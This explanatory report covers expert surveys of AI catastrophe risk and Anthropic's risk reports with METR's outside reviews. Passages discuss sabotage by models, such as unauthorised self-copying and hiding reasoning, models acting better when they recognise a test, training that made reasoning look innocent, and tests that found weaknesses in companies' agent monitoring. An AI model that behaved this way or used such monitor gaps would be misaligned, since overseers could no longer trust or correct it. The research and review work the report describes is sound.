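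*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, is the largest study of separate dangers from AI. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The experts answered in September 2025, then saw everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons, and could revise their answers in October and November. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

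The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic" precautions, that estimate fell to 12% and the estimate for competition between developers fell from 17% to 7%, but all 24 estimates stayed at 5% or more.

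Saeri and colleagues also ranked the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities, competition, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, concentration of power scored 3.47, and false information scored 3.44, so the order of these five means very little.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
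| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power | none | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
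| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |

The last figure is a mean and the others are medians.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasts depend most on how the event is defined. In the same survey, LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance by 2050 of a tenth of humanity dying and a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

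This explains most of the apparent conflict between LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 and the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues report for the same year. A $100 billion loss is enough for a catastrophe in their study, even if nobody dies. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that an event of at least $100 billion or 50 deaths would happen by 2031. If that answer assumes that the event happens by 2050 at all, as their answer for 2035 did, the overall chance is:

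0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

So the two groups roughly agree when asked a similar question. Some difference remains, because the 16% covers every way AI could do such damage and the 21.5% covers only one of 24.

The definition tends to get lost when other people repeat the figure. The University of Queensland (2026), where one of the study's leaders works, announced that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" over five years. Most readers will imagine mass deaths, although the statement goes on to mention financial losses. Oddly, the figure is also too low as a summary of the answers. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one, which is 21.5%. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

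1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. Asking for it would still have been useful, because an expert who gives 10% to each of many risks but finds a combined 85% too high has to decide whether the risks overlap heavily or the separate answers were too high.

### Who answers, and on what kind of form

People who choose to work on a danger usually think it is serious. At a February 2026 summit for people concerned with existential risk, the median attendee gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That is five times the AI researchers' median for a similar outcome with no deadline. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own survey. Some of their experts nominated themselves, and all rated only their own specialties, where they may be especially worried.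 Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey.

Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's progress. These people may expect powerful AI sooner but may also expect it to turn out well, so the effect on their risk estimates is hard to predict.

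The answer format matters most for small probabilities. Saeri and colleagues had each expert distribute 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest figures in the study. Most risks came out well below 20%, so the experts weren't simply doing this, but having five levels probably pulled some answers toward 20%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 can't express it in whole points and has to choose between zero and 1%, which is 100 times too high.

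Averaging gives the highest answers a lot of influence. If nine experts say 1% and one says 60%, the mean is 6.9% and the median is 1%. Neither is wrong, but the mean mainly reflects one very worried expert, whose concern doesn't show in the median at all. Survey forms can presumably also push answers down, for instance by asking for odds of "1 in …" next to examples such as lightning strikes. An institution could measure how much its form matters by giving two versions to randomly chosen halves of the same group.

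### A narrower danger with a higher probability

In a 2023 survey of researchers, AI Impacts varied the wording of its question about AI catastrophe. It asked some researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Losing control is one way this could happen, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. But the median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second.

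Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The change in wording doubled the estimate among people from the same field in the same month, even though a disaster from one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. A factor of two therefore seems a fair minimum for the uncertainty in any single survey figure.

Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. The researchers' median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence") was 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead ("full automation of labor"), the median was 2116. AI Impacts reports that these two questions always get very different answers, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

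Even the organisers of a survey can misdescribe what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers to one question as direct forecasts of AI progress, but panelists had predicted how the panel would later judge that progress. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected both the announcement and the report.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

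Thirty-eight of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
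|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes count as four mistakes or one. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would show that all four together were about 65 times more likely on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters'. But all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, each group's average probability favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

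The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much better than the typical individual's but still did not beat the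 trend formula.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

This result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant, because there were only 38 questions, few of them about AI, and the participants were all fairly accurate, which makes any connection harder to detect. But the record so far gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse. Questions due to resolve in 2030 will allow a better test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

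More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compares 18 months of forecasts with events. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment yet.

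The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from 264 panel members, both experts and superforecasters, who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single rise could be a response to surprising news, but a rise every year would mean that the forecasts are too low.

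If the panel underestimated progress, it probably also underestimated risk. In the panel's own answers, the median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rises from 0.3% to 1% if rapid progress is assumed to be certain, and the median for 2100 rises from 5% to 10%. So if the only mistake is about speed, the published medians are too low by a factor of two to about three. A mistake about how dangerous powerful AI is could be much larger, and it can't be detected from benchmark scores or revenue.

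### Asking AI models instead

The Forecasting Research Institute has also started to collect forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard with the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026, the median forecast for the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times those of LEAP's experts. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

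Earlier experiments found that simulated experts were weak at forecasting distant and unprecedented events. There is now more reason to take their forecasts seriously, because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But that benchmark uses questions whose answers will be known soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but argues that researchers still need to learn how quickly their accuracy falls on unusual ones, such as what would follow if a certain event happened. The models could also have drawn on the human surveys, so their forecasts aren't an independent check on those surveys.

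Language models can answer the same question in fifty wordings every week without fatigue, so an institution could easily use them to measure wording effects like the one in AI Impacts' survey. It would still have to test separately whether people respond to wording in the same way.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

In July 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They went through the ways a forecaster might justify a probability and argued that none works for extinction from AI.

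An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but no past cases resemble an AI takeover. Forecasters could compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, or with the arrival of humans, who wiped out many other species. The estimate depends on which comparison (the reference class) they choose. Forecasters can sometimes calculate a probability from a well-tested theory instead, as astronomers do with asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of how AI would behave.

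That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no such record can exist for rare, extreme events. The mathematics of scoring forecasts supports their argument, since even thousands of repeated events are often too few to determine which of two small probabilities is right.

They also objected on political grounds, arguing that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number nobody can justify is not such a reason. They did not object to forecasting nearer events, such as what AI will be able to do next year, because people can check those forecasts. They supported policies that would help whether the risk turned out to be large or negligible.

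The main reply is that governments rely on probabilities even when they refuse to state them. A government that rejects a safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the danger were too unlikely to justify it. If officials never write down their estimate of that likelihood, nobody can ask how they reached it. In a 2024 essay, *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander added that people constantly need to discuss how likely one-off events are, and that good forecasters' probabilities for such events are well calibrated.

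Defenders can also point out that rough numbers can be checked for consistency in ways that vague words cannot. LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which lies between their figures for slow progress (2%) and rapid progress (10%), as it should. The answers to AI Impacts' two questions about extinction fail a similar check, and nobody would have noticed without numbers. However, passing these checks is not evidence of calibration, because LEAP's figures would still be consistent if they were all ten times too high.

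Both sides accept that the numbers are rough. One of their disagreements is about whether forecasting skill carries over to questions about extinction. Alexander's argument relies on forecasters who have done well on questions about elections or wars, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that this success shows anything about extinction. The tournament results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since accuracy did not help to settle the disagreement about long-term risk.

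People also disagree about who has to prove their case when the evidence is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. Kent and Price, writing about colliders and AI, put it on anyone who wants to impose or dismiss a risk to everyone else. No forecast can settle this disagreement, because it is about fairness and political authority. The reply that any policy implies a probability of catastrophe doesn't settle it either. A court that acquits a defendant for lack of evidence is not declaring that the defendant is probably innocent, and a government could refuse to ban something without believing that it is safe.

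How much this matters depends on the cost of the policy. LEAP's median of 0.3% by 2030, for an event that kills at least 800 million people, comes to at least 2.4 million expected deaths. Even if the experts' figure is 100 times too high, the remaining 24,000 are ample reason to make companies report dangerous incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor could support that rule without using any probability. A long halt to AI development would be so expensive that whether it is justified may depend on whether the risk is 0.3% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a survey median can't justify such a halt by itself. But the decision to continue development also relies on a judgement about the risk, and the people making it have no better record at predicting extinction than anyone else.

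### What a survey can tell an institution

A well-run survey shows what a defined group of people believes, which can be enough to correct a false claim. For example, over a third of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave human extinction or something equally bad at least a 10% chance, so a minister would be wrong to say that only a few eccentrics worry about extinction.

Comparisons within one survey are also more reliable than the absolute figures, because the same people answer on the same form. If a form doubles every answer, the ratio between any two answers stays the same. LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would, which is useful to a government that can influence the speed of progress. Saeri and colleagues' comparison of the world with and without precautions is weaker, because they described the precautions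 in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and because risks with high ratings had more room to fall.

Surveys of what experts want don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. One researcher might favour this at a 1% risk of catastrophe, while another might favour it only at 30%.

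Experts can agree and still be poorly calibrated, because people who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues can all make the same mistake. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Surveying 10,000 researchers would have measured the field's opinion more precisely, but the median would still have been about 28 years too late.

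The confidence intervals in these studies show how much the average answer might change if the studies had recruited other experts of the same kind. Saeri and colleagues, for example, give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their figure for dangerous capabilities. This does not mean that the true probability is likely to be in that range, and they say that their figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also showed experts one another's answers between rounds, which can correct misunderstandings but also gives people a reason to move towards the group. An institution that quotes such a survey should therefore publish the exact question and the spread of first-round answers, which the experts gave before seeing what the others thought.

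## AI companies' risk reports and the outsiders who review them

Most people who answer surveys about AI have only public information, while the companies know far more about their own models. Anthropic published the first of its risk reports in October 2025, and METR published five reviews of these reports in just over a year. Outsiders can therefore follow what Anthropic claimed, what the reviewers saw and how much of it they could share.

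### The 2025 pilot

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". It examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model running copies of itself without permission or distorting decisions inside a government. Its case against all nine used three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. A mistake in one of these claims would therefore weaken the case against several dangers at once.

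For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the full text of its report, a critique by another team inside the company, and sample data from its tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look innocent, which would make the reasoning less useful to anyone checking it. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Its own staff had apparently believed the first answer, and a reviewer who read only the finished report would have had no reason to doubt it.

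Other checks were less thorough. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's official answers, and the company asked for volunteers. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one employee. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model.

METR agreed with the rating, although it thought the report was too confident about what the model's written reasoning could reveal. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved the report, but readers saw a milder review than the original report would have received. METR has since dealt with this by publishing two reviews, one of the report as it arrived and one of the corrected version, and recommends reading the first.

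In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted the same risk rating as for the previous generation of models, "very low but not negligible", but now found several of the claims behind it weak. Its main worry this time was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed more.

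### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic also considered whether its models could take over scientific research, which might speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so could not automate research. Most of the company's tests could no longer show that the model lacked this ability, because it already scored near the top of them. According to METR, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

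The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was one in a million.

Some arithmetic shows how little such an answer supports. If only a model that can replace a researcher could cause this kind of catastrophe, then:

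P(catastrophe) = P(the model can replace a researcher) × P(catastrophe if it can)

Suppose "very low" means less than 1 in 10,000. The survey only limits the first factor to 50%, so the second has to be below 1 in 5,000, and the survey contained no evidence about the second factor. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. If everyone had chosen the <1% option and been right, the second factor would only have to be below 1 in 100.

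The answers were also less unanimous than they appeared. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold", but five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. The company contacted those five and concluded that they had meant a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact people whose first answers implied low risk. METR saw no sign that the company pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Staff also read in the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule a danger in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

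One of the five never gave a direct answer to the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant problem, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The accurate result was that 15 people gave the model less than a 50% chance and one did not answer. This barely changes the statistics. Even if the 15 were a random sample of the company's researchers, the 95% upper bound on the share who would have answered 50% or more is:

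1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

The miscount matters more as a sign of how carefully the company handled its main piece of evidence.

METR had reason to distrust even a large, neutral survey, because in a 2025 trial it had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. It also saw a gap in the argument, since AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing anyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. By November, METR found something close to this happening at Anthropic.

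METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research during months of public use. This conclusion seems reasonable for May, but much of the evidence for it came from releasing the model, and most of that evidence did not exist in February, when Anthropic had to decide whether the risk was acceptable. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had also built a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

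### From "very low" to "low"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a new 186-page report covering the period up to 15 July. It raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI systems. Anthropic's staff were using the most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. A more capable model with more access can do more damage if its aims are wrong, so a higher rating makes sense even without new evidence of bad aims.

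Neither "low" nor "very low" has a stated probability, and both Anthropic and its reviewer, METR, have used the terms loosely. In its summary of the pilot review, METR called the sabotage risk from Opus 4 "low", but later in the same document called it "very low". In its February argument about automated research, Anthropic likewise cited evidence that the risk was "low for the time being" and concluded that it was "very low". Nobody remarked on the difference at the time, but it made headlines in August.

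Publishing a scale would easily fix this. If "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, readers could see that the rating had moved and roughly how far it might have moved. They could also dispute the scale itself. METR's advice about the staff survey, to offer finer options or ask for a percentage, also applies to the company's own ratings.

The August report also disclosed a lapse in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for about 11 months, the company did not apply the filters that stop its models from helping to make such weapons to its contractors' conversations. The lapse lasted until April 2026, so it was under way when Anthropic wrote its February report. METR had reviewed only the part of that report about automated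 research, and it lacked the expertise to review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reader who knew only that an outsider had reviewed "the Risk Report" could easily have assumed that somebody had checked those sections too.

But the public learned about the lapse because the company published it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he now thought he had been wrong to be sceptical of these documents, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. He added that this held only if the company was not leaving out the worst of it, which outsiders cannot check.

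### Slightly less than two, or roughly two

The August report also stated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as two conditions. The company must see, or expect to see, its models improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI, not from more computing power.

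METR read both the public report and a private version. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what each said about the speed-up. The table adds the later statements:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Wording or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, public report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 14 August | Anthropic, private version | Just under two and probably an overestimate, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
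| Early November | Anthropic, stock market filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or three times would not be surprising |
| 10 November | Anthropic, amended filing | Threshold met, because of what the company expects from future models |

The public sentence left out the company's uncertainty, though it was defensible because the company's best estimate was below two and the company suspected that even this was too high. Brinsa reports that METR used the private version to calculate one early indicator of the speed-up. The result was 1.97, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If that indicator was as uncertain as METR's own benchmark estimate, which had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure was above two would be about 46%. Most readers would take "not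 yet" to mean that the chance was much lower.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed in current models. The definition allows either basis, so it is hard to see why a company whose best estimate was just under two, and whose models were improving quickly, did not already expect to reach two in August.

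### How METR measured the acceleration

METR published its own estimate on the same day as the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

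The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The 95% interval for the 1.9 estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the total uncertainty because it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of method.

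METR's judgement that the pace had roughly doubled applied only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. News coverage left out most of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

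Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the private evidence, checked whether the figures fit together. Progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods. For overall progress to double without faster growth in computing, she estimated that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so the amount of labour has to rise by a factor of:

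(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raised this to about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which she found surprisingly close. The match adds little evidence, though, because Cotra already knew about the 12 when she chose ten. Staff also voted in those polls by clicking on emojis, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR had rejected a more careful survey of the same company's employees.

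### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Forecasting the next year would require both METR's reasons and the bottleneck analysis.

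Redactions had been a much smaller issue in the pilot. Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic planned to remove from its own report. METR considered how much the company was removing, whether the stated reasons applied and outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. In November 2026, however, METR quoted Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

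Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company keeps some information secret because it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing, because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave a third reason for the November redactions, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

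The third reason deserves some weight, because if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing the best ways to speed it up would make the problem worse. Sharing secrets with reviewers is risky too. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But ways to speed up research are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's lead. The third reason also applies most strongly to the most worrying evidence. A government would need to know about proof that a certain method makes research much faster, but competitors would want that proof too.

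A verdict can still be informative when the evidence behind it is hidden, provided the reviewer would probably have said something else if the facts had been different. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July. The reader thinks METR would call a crossing "plausible" 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. After reading the review, the reader should believe:

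(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

However, "plausible" is a weak word. If METR would also have used it half the time when there was no crossing, the answer is only 41%. The exact wording of a conclusion matters much more when the evidence is redacted, and METR could have helped readers by giving a probability.

A second team reviewing the same private evidence would partly make up for the public's inability to see it, just as three centres check each asteroid's odds of impact. Mowshowitz suggests a more forceful remedy in which Congress demands the full report.

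### How independent METR is

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. It took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies measure and sell model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data. It had also secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so it hardly needed Anthropic's money. However, METR acknowledges that it uses access and tokens from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering in general, and a company that withdrew them would make much of that work harder.

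A weaker point is that the company decides which outsiders to invite. By October 2026, Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The company and its reviewer both know that the company can choose not to invite that reviewer again. Nothing in the record suggests, however, that Anthropic chose METR to get an easy review.

METR's access improved greatly over the year. For the pilot, it mostly read documents and asked questions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a later team with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. This kind of access can change a reviewer's conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can argue that progress has hardly accelerated apart from one jump, but the unreleased models make the faster trend visible. METR still depended on what Anthropic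 showed it, because Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. People who work for months in a company's offices may also come to see things as its staff do.

The companies' control over what METR may publish has varied from one project to another:

| Assessment | What the company could do to METR's text | What it removed |
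|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Check it for confidential information | Nothing |
| Study of four companies, early 2026 | Ask for redactions, but not block publication | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR notes it |
| Review of automated research, May 2026 | Redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that this had happened | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

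For the pilot, METR and Anthropic had only an informal understanding that the check would not extend to conclusions about risk. METR explained the veto in the May review by saying that the process was still a pilot, and it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future. Even an unused veto can affect a review, since a reviewer who might lose months of work has a reason to soften its wording. There is no evidence that METR did so. While the veto was in force, it published a review that rejected the company's main evidence.

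That leaves METR relying on the companies' goodwill, and it had already admitted in its study of the four companies that it needs good relations with them. After the pilot, it also acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a company trying to game the review. Its reviews are therefore much better at catching honest mistakes, such as the answer about training pressure, than at catching deception. METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in all four reviews whose verdicts appear here. The ratings may have been right, and the detailed criticism suggests that METR was willing to disagree. But nobody has yet seen what happens when METR tells a company that its overall rating is wrong.

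### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind concentrate on what each model can do. OpenAI publishes a "system card" with a major release, and Google DeepMind publishes model cards and reports under its Frontier Safety Framework. These documents describe tests of dangerous abilities and compare the results with levels the company set in advance. OpenAI calls its levels "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls its own "critical capability levels". When a model reaches a level, the company should have certain safeguards in place.

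Documents that report test results have an advantage over Anthropic's risk ratings, because other people can sometimes repeat a test, whereas nobody can repeat a judgement that a risk is "very low". But test results don't establish how risky a model is. A model might reach a capability level and be well guarded, or stay below it and be dangerous in a way the tests don't cover. Anthropic publishes system cards as well as risk reports. The risk reports add the argument that leads from the tests to a conclusion about catastrophe, and METR could criticise that argument only because the company had written it down.

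METR's list of publications up to November 2026 contains five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of a comparable report from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. METR has examined OpenAI in other ways. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, it tested the model and asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions, as it later did with Anthropic. Lucas Sato, who worked on the evaluation, wrote that its redactions, which did not affect the conclusions, covered details about that list, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report.

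In October 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In March 2026, METR had tested part of Anthropic's monitoring in the same way. Both tests revealed previously unknown weaknesses. They provide better evidence about the monitoring than a written review could, because the testers tried the system instead of judging a description of it. But the tests cover much less than a written review can, because a company's case for safety depends on many things besides its monitoring.

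### Levels of assurance

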